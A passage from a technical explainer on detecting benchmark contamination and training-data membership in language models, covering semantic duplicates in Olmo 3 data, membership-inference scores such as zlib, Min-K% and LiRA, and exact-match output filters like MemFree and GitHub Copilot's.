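| Llama 2, 13B | GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| CodeLlama, 13B | HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Translation has a similar effect. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on translated test questions and then tested them in English. Training on a Spanish version of MMLU raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score from 63.8% to 80.6%, and training on a Chinese version raised it to 71.1%. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, a French version raised the score from 42.0% to 95.1%. The results for ARC-Challenge were less consistent. An Italian version raised the score from 60.8% to 79.9%, but a Korean one lowered it to 46.2%. Llama 3 had translated the questions itself, and Yao and colleagues suggest that poor translations may explain the uneven results.

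Both experiments were designed to make the models memorise the questions. For MMLU, for example, Yang and colleagues trained their model on the rewritten questions 16 times. The results show that a model can benefit from seeing test questions without their exact wording. They don't establish how much real scores are inflated, because ordinary training data contains far fewer reworded questions and repeats them less often.

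### Semantic duplicates in real training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for semantic duplicates that nobody had planted. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the text's problem is enough to solve the question. The search covered a 1% sample of the text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages.

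The search found at least one duplicate of every question in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises, and of 75.9% of a set of problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It covered only a small part of the data, so the true share for Codeforces is probably higher.

They then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
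|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram match, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already filtered the data once, which may have removed the copies that are easiest to match and made these methods look weaker than they are. Even so, the methods together would miss nearly all the remaining duplicates.

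Few of these duplicates are paraphrases. Of the Codeforces duplicates, 63.2% state a different problem that the same algorithm solves, 9.9% reword the problem in the same language, and 1.6% are in another human language. For MBPP, the figures are 42.9%, 19.3% and 1.0%.

It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its "duplicate" is a line of code that computes that volume. Any programmer who learned from public code would have seen something similar. Singh and colleagues argue that a model can do better than chance only because of what it learned from its training data, and that not all such data is contamination.

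To find out whether the duplicates inflate scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The model should have improved only on the duplicated half if it had just memorised those questions, and also on a related benchmark if it had learned a general skill.

The results differed between benchmarks. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86 to 88% on both halves, but did not change on a second set of detective stories. The paper calls this pattern shallow generalisation. The comparison is weak evidence, because the model scored 28% on the second set, where guessing would give about 24%, so those stories may have been too hard for it. On MBPP, accuracy on the half without duplicates rose from 46.4% to 53.6%, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. These gains look more like a real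 improvement in programming. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, duplicates barely helped, and one type of duplicate lowered accuracy.

Training on non-duplicate texts about similar topics did not significantly raise any score, so topic similarity alone does not explain the gains.

In a further experiment with a more realistic number of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each of 125 questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 questions than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

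It is unclear how realistic this number is. The rate of four per 10,000 is an estimate for MBPP, while MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data. An appendix to the same paper describes tens to a hundred duplicates of each MBPP question among about 350 million texts, a rate more than a thousand times lower. That count may be too low because the search examined only a limited number of texts per question. The experiment is good evidence that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on questions they don't copy, but the size of the effect in real models is unknown.

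### Searching by meaning

The usual alternative to matching is embedding search, which looks for the training texts most similar in meaning to each test question. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

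Texts can be similar in meaning without being duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found almost no duplicates among pairs with a similarity below 0.35, but even above 0.8 only 60 to 85% of pairs were duplicates. A developer who removed everything above 0.8 would therefore lose harmless texts and still miss many duplicates with lower scores.

Most researchers therefore use embeddings only to shortlist pairs, then have a language model judge each one. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on MMLU questions in algebra, sociology and US history, using 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each subject. The table gives the F1 scores for the subjects in that order.

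| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram matching | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Embeddings, standard model | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.18 / 0.02 / 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.93 / 0.99 / 0.11 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Shortlist plus language-model judge | 0.96 / 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.98 |

The standard embedding model failed on translations and the multilingual one on reworded history questions, while the judge did well on everything. The test was fairly easy, because random pairs of questions rarely resemble each other. In a real search, the judge gets a shortlist of the texts most likely to confuse it.

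Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, a version of Google's Gemini, against labels they had assigned by hand. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. But when the training text posed a more general problem than the test question, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

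Even a low false-positive rate matters when the judge examines many pairs. The search took up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and a question counted as contaminated if any candidate was a duplicate. With 500 candidates, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about five false alarms per question. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model recheck every flagged pair.

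Searching by meaning also takes much more computation than matching. Embedding 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end GPUs. At that speed, embedding the 46 terabytes that Xu and colleagues indexed in 50 days on one server without GPUs would take about a year. The judge then makes up to 234,000 comparisons for the 468 Codeforces problems, compared with about 164 billion without the shortlist.

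A smaller trained model could reduce the cost of judging. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two open models on the judge's labels. The trained model found 89% of the duplicates for MBPP, with 98% precision, and 84% for Codeforces, with 97% precision. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates, so precision would be lower in ordinary training data, where duplicates are much rarer.

Inexact string search can find more than exact matching but less than embeddings. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a program that finds phrases despite replaced, added or removed words. It gives each word a vector and looks for phrases whose words are similar to those in the query, in the same order. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the training data. It then extends each one with words similar to "gold", discards phrases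 that never occur to keep the number of candidates manageable, and does the same for "medal".

95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, and Xu and colleagues needed slightly less space for a collection several times larger. Yoneda and colleagues report that the program finds contamination that existing methods miss.

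SoftMatcha 2 could probably match "eats three" with "consumes three", a rewording that an 8-gram search would miss. But it gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, although questions about them may have different answers. Because it works phrase by phrase, it is also unlikely to find a different problem with the same solution, which is the most common kind of duplicate in the programming data.

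### Accidental and deliberate rewording

A developer who wanted a higher score could act as an adaptive attacker and rewrite test questions until no detector recognised them, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment. N-gram matching offers no protection against this, because six substitutions are enough to hide a 52-word question. An outside auditor would need to search the training data by meaning, and the developer could refuse to provide the data.

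Many reworded questions probably get into training data by accident. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises that researchers generated with an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 questions (12.8%) in it, though nothing suggests that anyone intended this. A model that has seen a benchmark may reproduce its questions in different words when asked for new exercises. As developers train on more synthetic text, such duplicates are likely to become more common.

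The training text alone does not show whether a reworded benchmark question got there by accident or on purpose, and the effect on the score may be the same. A developer who wants to avoid accidental duplicates can search the synthetic datasets by meaning, as they carry the greatest risk and are often much smaller than the web data. To deal with deliberate rewording, evaluators need questions written after the developer trained the model.

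### Interpreting an overlap report

When a developer reports no overlap with a benchmark, one program, using one n-gram length and threshold, found no close copy in the datasets it searched. This is useful because whole copies with answers are common on the web and are the easiest for a model to memorise. It does not rule out paraphrases, translations or other problems with the same solution.

Filtering training data may not remove even exact copies of benchmark questions. The Olmo team filtered its training data and reported a score on ZebraLogic, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for the final stage of training. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and they attribute the rise to the duplicates. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find it because Olmo's training data is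 public. They can't search the training data of most commercial models, so they have to rely on tests of the models' behaviour.

A high overlap figure can also mislead. Singh and colleagues found matches for up to about half of the questions in COPA and SIQA, two sets of common-sense questions, but no measurable effect on any model's score. The shared phrases may have been too ordinary to help. Developers who report overlap should therefore also give the model's accuracy on the flagged and unflagged questions, along with the n-gram length and threshold.

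Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improves on one set of programming problems but not on another of similar difficulty, duplicates in the training data may be part of the reason, even if the search found none.

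## Inferring from a model's probabilities whether it was trained on a text

Membership inference means using the probabilities a model gives to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. Outsiders who cannot search the training data may still be able to obtain these probabilities for any text they choose. Publishers would like to use membership inference to show that a company trained on their articles, privacy auditors to look for personal records, and evaluators to check benchmark scores.

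The simplest method is the loss test introduced earlier, which treats a low loss as evidence that the model was trained on the text. But training usually lowers a text's loss by less than the normal variation in loss between texts. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) report in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text. If ordinary texts have losses between 2 and 4, a text whose loss fell from 3 to 2.7 through training is still in the middle of the range.

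Easy texts, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, a standard software licence, or one sentence repeated many times, have a low loss under almost any model. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* that a text that switches between languages can have a high loss even if the model was trained on it.

### Correcting for easy text

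Most membership scores therefore compare a text's loss with an estimate of how difficult the text is. In the table, L(x) is the loss of text x, and a low score suggests that x was in the training data.

| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L(x) | Nothing |
| zlib | L(x) / size of x in bytes after zlib compression | Repetition |
| Min-K% | Average of −ln p over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities p | Easy tokens that hide a few improbable ones |
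| Neighbours | L(x) − average loss of copies of x with some words replaced | The difficulty of similar texts |
| Lower case | L(x) / L(x in lower case) | The difficulty of the same words without their capitals |
| Reference model | L(x) − loss of x under a second model | The difficulty of x for a model that probably did not train on it |

Two invented texts of 230 characters each illustrate the zlib score. The first repeats "Thank you for waiting." ten times. The second is a delivery note with a name, a street address and an order number. In this example, both have a loss of 0.5.

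| Text | Loss | Size after zlib | Loss / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 0.5 | 33 bytes | 0.0152 |
| Delivery note | 0.5 | about 170 bytes | about 0.0029 |

The loss test cannot separate the repeated "Thank you for waiting." from the delivery note. The delivery note's zlib score is about five times lower, which makes it a much stronger candidate for having been in the training data. A language model can predict the tenth "Thank you for waiting." from the first nine, which is enough to explain that text's low loss. The order number in the delivery note is hard to guess unless the model has seen it before.

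The zlib correction has two weaknesses. A software licence contains little repetition, so zlib compresses it poorly, even though it appears on thousands of web pages and most models predict it well. The score also depends on length, because the loss is an average per token while the compressed size is a total. A delivery note twice as long with the same loss would have roughly half the score, so the texts being compared should be similar in length.

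Min-K% scores a text by the average loss of its least probable tokens, because an average over the whole text can hide a few surprising ones. For example, two ten-token texts both have an average loss of 1 if every token in the first has a loss of 1, while the second has nine tokens with a loss of 0.5 and one with a loss of 5.5. With k at 20, the score is the average loss of the two least probable tokens, which is 1 for the first text and 3 for the second. The reasoning is that a text the model has never seen is likely to contain a few surprising words, while training should have made even the odd words of a training text more predictable.

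The loss and Min-K% scores each need one pass of the model per text, and the zlib score also needs one call to a compressor. The neighbour score can take hundreds of passes per text, according to Chang and colleagues. The reference score needs a second model trained on similar but separate data, and such a model rarely exists.

### Where the zlib score comes from

Carlini and colleagues introduced the zlib score to find memorised passages in text generated by GPT-2. They produced three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For the first set, they gave the model no prompt. For the second, they made its choice of the first 20 or so tokens more random, and for the third, they had it continue short snippets of web pages.

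They ranked each set by six scores and took 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each ranking, or 1,800 samples in all. They searched the web for exact matches, and GPT-2's developers then compared the samples with the training data. About a third, 604 different samples, contained memorised text. The table shows how many of each 100 samples did.

| Score used for ranking | No prompt | More random start | Web snippets |
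|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Comparison with medium-sized GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Comparison with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |

The zlib score did best on all three sets, ahead of the comparisons with a second language model. Perplexity did badly because most of its highest-ranked samples generated without a prompt were repeated phrases, which zlib compresses well.

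But zlib mostly found text that occurs often on the web, such as news headlines and licences. It found only one sample of random-looking data, such as an identifier or an encoded string, whereas the comparisons with the small and medium models found 13 and 10. So an auditor looking for leaked passwords or keys would do better to compare against a second model, even though that method found fewer samples overall.

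These results show that GPT-2 had memorised some texts so well that their scores stood out, but not that we can use the scores to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The samples came from the top 0.5% of each ranking, and nobody knows how many memorised passages ranked lower. OpenAI had also trained GPT-2 on its data about 12 times, while developers usually train larger models on most of their data about once.

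### Near-chance results on pretrained models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested every score in the table except the lower-case comparison. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The Pile's creators set aside a test portion from the same sources, so Duan and colleagues could compare texts that differed little except in whether the models had trained on them.

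No score reached an AUROC of 0.6 on any model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, except on code from GitHub, where the best was 0.717. For the largest model, on a sample of the whole Pile, the loss test scored 0.513, zlib 0.515, Min-K% 0.521 and the reference model 0.558. The zlib correction, which had worked well on GPT-2's output, made almost no difference here.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that a single training pass through a huge collection leaves little trace of any one text. When they tested other models trained for several passes over the same data, the scores improved with each additional pass.

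The second reason is that unseen texts overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 41% of the 7-grams in unseen medical papers and 77% of those in unseen code also occurred in the Pile. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that, under a strict definition, a lightly edited training text no longer counts as a member, even if it still contains the same sensitive information. The loss test also misses such texts. When Duan and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 10% of genuinely unseen texts and then replaced one random token in each training text, the test flagged none of the edited texts.

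The scores work much better after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small set of texts. In *Win-k*, Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy (2025) fine-tuned small models with two passes over sets of short texts, then tested the scores on 350 members and 350 non-members. On Wikipedia text, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.985 for a Pythia model with a billion parameters and 0.741 for one with 70 million. The zlib score had a slightly lower AUROC for both models. The near-chance results therefore reflect how little trace of a text pretraining leaves, and an auditor can expect these scores to work better if the model was trained on the suspected text recently and repeatedly.

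### Why earlier tests looked better

Several papers had reported AUROCs above 0.7 for pretrained models, and most had chosen members and non-members by date. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The training data of any model trained between those dates could include only the first group, so the labels are probably correct. But the two groups also differ in subjects, names and vocabulary.

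Duan and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the non-members. The table gives AUROCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on Wikipedia articles.

| Score | Non-members from the Pile's test portion | Only those with at most 20% of 7-grams in the training data | Articles written from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
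| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Neighbours | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |

The model and the members' source stayed the same, so the AUROCs are higher because the non-members are less like the training data. Newer articles contain new names and terms, which are harder for the model to predict, and only 13.9% of their 7-grams occur in the Pile.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" tests that use only the text, not the model. They compared these tests with the best published results on eight test sets.

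| Test set | Measure | Best published test | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
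| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind tests are very simple. One labels a text a member if it contains no date later than a cut-off. On WikiMIA, this test found 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published test. A classifier that learned which words are typical of members and non-members raised the figure to 94.7%. For the arXiv papers from all earlier months, Das and colleagues labelled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later.

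Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but does not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label for submissions to a computer-vision conference. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

Some of the blind tests beat the published scores by only tiny margins, and those based on words had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of both groups. The published scores may still have drawn some information from the model, but they cannot count as evidence of membership, since a method with no access to the model did at least as well.

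ReCaLL, a method from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RECALL*, shows how far a result can depend on the test set. It measures how the log-probability of a text changes when other texts, known not to be in the training data, come before it:

ReCaLL = log-probability of x after the other texts / log-probability of x alone.

If putting other texts before a text lowers its log-probability from −200 to −210, its ReCaLL score is 1.05. Xie and colleagues found that the log-probability falls further for members, so a high score suggests membership. On WikiMIA the average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.91, far above the other methods. On the Pile's own split, the average was between 0.53 and 0.57. The preceding texts in the WikiMIA test came from the non-members and were therefore recent, so they may have made other recent texts easier to predict. In that case, the score would partly reflect a text's date.

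### Stronger tests and their cost

The near-chance results left open whether the scores were too crude or there was nothing to find. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) addressed this question with LiRA, one of the strongest known tests. LiRA compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, which the tester has to train. The study applied it to models of up to a billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. LiRA did better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

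LiRA's results are modest for the computation it requires. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a single billion-parameter reference model trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would take about two weeks, and LiRA needs many such models. For a commercial model hundreds of times larger, only the developer or another very large company could afford the test, and an outsider would also lack suitable training data.

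Chang and colleagues tried to extract more information from the target model's own probabilities. One of their corrections divides the loss by token diversity, the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number. In the earlier example, the repeated sentence has about 5 different tokens out of 50, a diversity of 0.1, so its score is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If the delivery note has 45 different tokens out of 60, its score is about 0.67. This has much the same effect as the zlib correction but needs no compressor. Their full method also uses how quickly the loss falls over a text and how much it fluctuates. On the smallest Pythia model, it found only 23.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but this was more than the loss test (6.7%) or Min-K% (12.2%) found.

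Fine-tuned models again give a stronger signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting them from left to right. A tester can hide many different sets of words and collect a separate measurement from each. Their method improved AUROC by 30% relative to the best earlier one, but it needs those repeated measurements and a reference model, ideally the same model before fine-tuning.

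Testing many texts together strengthens the inference with less computation. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.55 for single texts. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging them over 100 texts raises the AUROC to about 0.90, and averaging over 500 raises it above 0.99.

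Testing many texts together is promising for benchmarks, which usually contain hundreds of questions. But averaging magnifies every consistent difference between two sets, including differences in wording. If a blind test has an AUROC of 0.55 on single questions, it too would reach 0.90 on groups of 100. A fair comparison set therefore matters even more than it does for single texts.

### Benchmark contamination without the training data

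For closed models, a membership test could in principle replace n-gram search of the training data if the service returns probabilities. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that works without them, in which a tester has the model continue the start of a text and counts how many n-grams the output shares with the real continuation.

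Recent training methods make it harder to infer whether a model was trained on a text. Developers now improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers to a question and receives a reward for correct ones. This does not directly train the model to assign a high probability to the question's text or to any fixed answer. A model can therefore be trained on a test question without showing the low loss that most membership scores rely on.

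Tao, Wang and colleagues (October 2025) measured the effect in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, using two sets of competition maths problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and two sets of artificial logic puzzles. They trained models on some problems from each set with reinforcement learning, held out others, and applied the scores to the models' answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

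| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| ReCaLL | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Tao and colleagues' own method, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, then shows it its answer and prompts it for a different solution. The method compares the entropy of the model's predictions, token by token, in the two answers. If the two patterns are very similar, the model has probably settled on one way of solving the problem, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign that it was trained on that problem. Self-Critique requires two full answers per question, so it is no longer a low-compute statistic.

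An AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 is too low to support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular question. The AIME results are also noisy because each year's set has only 30 problems. Half of them went into training, and with 15 problems in each group, chance alone typically moves the AUROC by about 0.1. The evidence that perplexity and Min-K% fail is stronger, since they fail on both models and, in a further test, with three different reinforcement learning algorithms.

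Later training can also hide exposure that was detectable at first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, ran ten detectors on models that had seen test questions during fine-tuning. Immediately after fine-tuning, some of the simple scores had an average AUROC of about 0.73. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the simple scores moved towards chance, even though the benchmark results were still inflated by the earlier exposure. The models had become more confident on unseen questions too, which closed the gap that the detectors relied on.

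Wang and colleagues also tested reasoning models whose final stage of training included test questions with worked solutions. Most detectors were close to chance from the start, because the models were equally confident on similar questions they had not been trained on. This fits the evidence from Olmo 3 that training on some of a benchmark's questions can raise scores on the rest. Many developers use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning anyway, which can remove detectable traces even when no one means to hide them. A negative result on a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the model was not trained on test questions.

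### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may show traces of a text even when its output doesn't. *Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026) proposes using probes, simple classifiers applied to the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. An earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models deliberately trained on test questions once or twice. Both groups of questions in the second test came from the same dataset. Braun argues that the WikiMIA score partly reflects the difference in dates between that benchmark's two groups of texts.

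Braun's procedure compares the suspect questions with a reference set twice as large that the model was not trained on. It includes several steps meant to rule out other explanations.

1. It reads the model's activity at the end of the question, before the answer. Otherwise the probe might detect only that the model can solve the question.
2. It trains a probe at every layer of the model and looks at how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The overall level of accuracy mostly reflects differences in wording.
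3. It splits half of the reference set into two groups and runs the probes on those. The model has seen neither group, so whatever pattern appears must have another cause, and the procedure subtracts it.
4. It shuffles the labels many times to see how often chance produces an equally strong result.

In simulations, the procedure kept false alarms near the intended 5%. On real models, it found no contamination in any comparison, including those with models deliberately trained on the test questions. One comparison initially gave a p-value of 0.0075, but that figure left out variation in the step 3 correction, which depends on how the reference set is split. Repeating the correction with different splits showed that it varied more than the chance results in step 4. When Braun included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, above the usual limit of 0.05.

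The method therefore failed to detect known exposure. Either one or two repetitions leave no detectable trace in a model, or the correction is too noisy to reveal it. Braun does not settle which. The result is still a useful warning about other probes, because a researcher who treated the correction as exact would have reported a discovery.

Braun also describes a test by Oren and colleagues that needs no unseen questions. The test compares the probability of a benchmark's questions in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability. If that order is more probable than all 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 1/100. The test works only if the training data contained the benchmark as a file in that order, so it misses paraphrases and questions that leaked one at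 a time.

### What a fair test needs

Members and non-members should come from the same source and period. A developer can arrange this by choosing half of a set of texts at random and leaving it out of training. Outsiders can use a model such as Pythia, whose training collection has a test portion, though some of its sources change over time. A third option is to commission new questions that match the old ones. GSM1k does this for the maths benchmark GSM8K, matching the share of people who solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Most benchmarks have no matched set like this. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for membership tests that is designed to control for confounders across several stages of training.

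Whoever builds the two sets should then try to tell them apart without the model, using dates, word counts and short n-grams. If a blind classifier does no better than chance on texts it has not trained on, the comparison is probably fair. If it does better, its result is the baseline a membership score has to beat. For anyone with access to the training data, Duan and colleagues also suggest comparing the n-gram overlap of the chosen non-members with that of texts known to have been held out from the same source.

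The result should also include the share of members found at a low false-positive rate, because a false accusation can do serious harm. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles that a company never trained on, a test with a 1% false-positive rate will flag about 100 of them. Measuring a rate that low takes far more unseen texts than many studies have. With the 15 unseen problems from one year of AIME, a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of almost 7%.

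## Checking outputs for memorised text

A company that runs a model often needs to stop it from reproducing private or copyrighted passages, which is a more direct problem than working out what was in the training data. If the company has a copy of the text it wants to protect, it can compare each answer with that text as the model writes. N-gram matching is fast enough to do this at every token.

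### An exact-match filter

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a filter of this kind, MemFree, which works in three steps.

1. Before deployment, the developer stores the 10-grams of the protected text in an index, counting in tokens.
2. Each time the model proposes a token, the filter looks up the 10-gram made of that token and the nine before it.
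3. If the index contains the 10-gram, the filter rules the token out and the model tries its next most probable one.

A simpler filter would wait for the whole answer, reject it if it contains copied text, and have the model try again. But a model that has memorised a passage well may produce it every time, and then the user gets no answer.

The index is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which converts it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is still 0, the developer never added that n-gram. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably in the index, although other n-grams may have set those bits. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored n-gram, but it sometimes reports one that it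 doesn't contain. For N different n-grams and a false-match rate f, it needs

bits = −N × ln f / (ln 2)².

A Bloom filter with a false-match rate of 1% uses about 9.6 bits per n-gram, so a billion 10-grams take up 1.2 gigabytes. Storing the tokens themselves at two bytes each would take 20 gigabytes. Lowering the false-match rate to 0.1% increases the filter's size to only 1.8 gigabytes.

Ippolito and colleagues indexed the Pile, the dataset used to train the GPT-Neo models. An index of all its 10-grams would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes. They kept only those that occur at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text, which reduced the index to 1.6 gigabytes. 10-gram look-ups were fast, and 10,000 of them took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

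Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model exactly completed more than 12,000 passages from its training data, the Pile, when given their openings. With the filter on, it completed only four exactly, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile. A private letter may occur only once, so an operator who wants to protect it has to index even text that occurs once.

### How long a match should be

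Choosing a match length involves the same trade-off as in searches for benchmark questions. Even a filter that requires a ten-token match can block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for a range of standard tasks against the filter to estimate how often it would interfere with legitimate answers. Among summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often part of the name of a law. But the filter blocked only 3.0% of the 10-grams in those summaries, and the Bloom filter's false-match rate of 1% accounts for about a third of that. In one set of Russian texts, the filter blocked 42.9% of 10-grams. GPT-Neo's tokeniser, built for English, splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a few words.

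The effect of a false match depends on what the filter does next. At a false-match rate of 1%, an entirely original 50-token answer has about a 40% chance of at least one false match. When this happens, MemFree only changes a token, which a reader may not notice. A filter that refused the whole answer would need a much lower rate.

An invented record shows the opposite problem. "Anna Berg lives at 14 Mill Lane and her telephone number ends in 4071" has 14 words and therefore contains five 10-word sequences. All five include "telephone", so a 10-word filter misses the record if a model writes "phone" instead. A five-word filter would still catch this version because "Anna Berg lives at 14" is unchanged. But if the model also replaces "lives" with "resides", "and" with "while", and "ends" with "finishes", no five-word sequence from the original remains, even though the output still contains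 the name, the address and the digits.

### Near-copies that pass the filter

MemFree can turn an exact copy into a near-copy. When it blocks a token, the model may output a synonym, a misspelling or different punctuation instead, then return to the memorised passage. The model can then copy nine more tokens before the filter blocks another. A 50-token passage can therefore get through with five tokens changed and the other 90% copied.

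Ippolito and colleagues measured near-copying with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the words and short phrases that two texts share. They counted an output as memorised if its BLEU score against the real continuation was above 0.75. When the models ran without a filter, they found up to twice as many memorised passages this way as by exact matching. With the MemFree filter on, the average BLEU score was still about 0.6 for every size of model tested.

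The best-documented filter in a commercial product is in GitHub Copilot, a code assistant. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an option to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. According to GitHub's current documentation, the optional filter still compares about 150 characters with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com, which excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub says Copilot shortens or discards a suggestion that matches. Some Copilot products can't block matches, so they show references to the matching code instead.

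GitHub reports that matches typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot suggestions. This figure excludes near-copies that fall outside the matching rule. When Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022 with blocking on, it still produced well-known public code with changes to names, formatting or capitalisation. It did so most readily when the prompt was in an altered style, but sometimes did so with ordinary prompts too.

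### Rewriting copied passages

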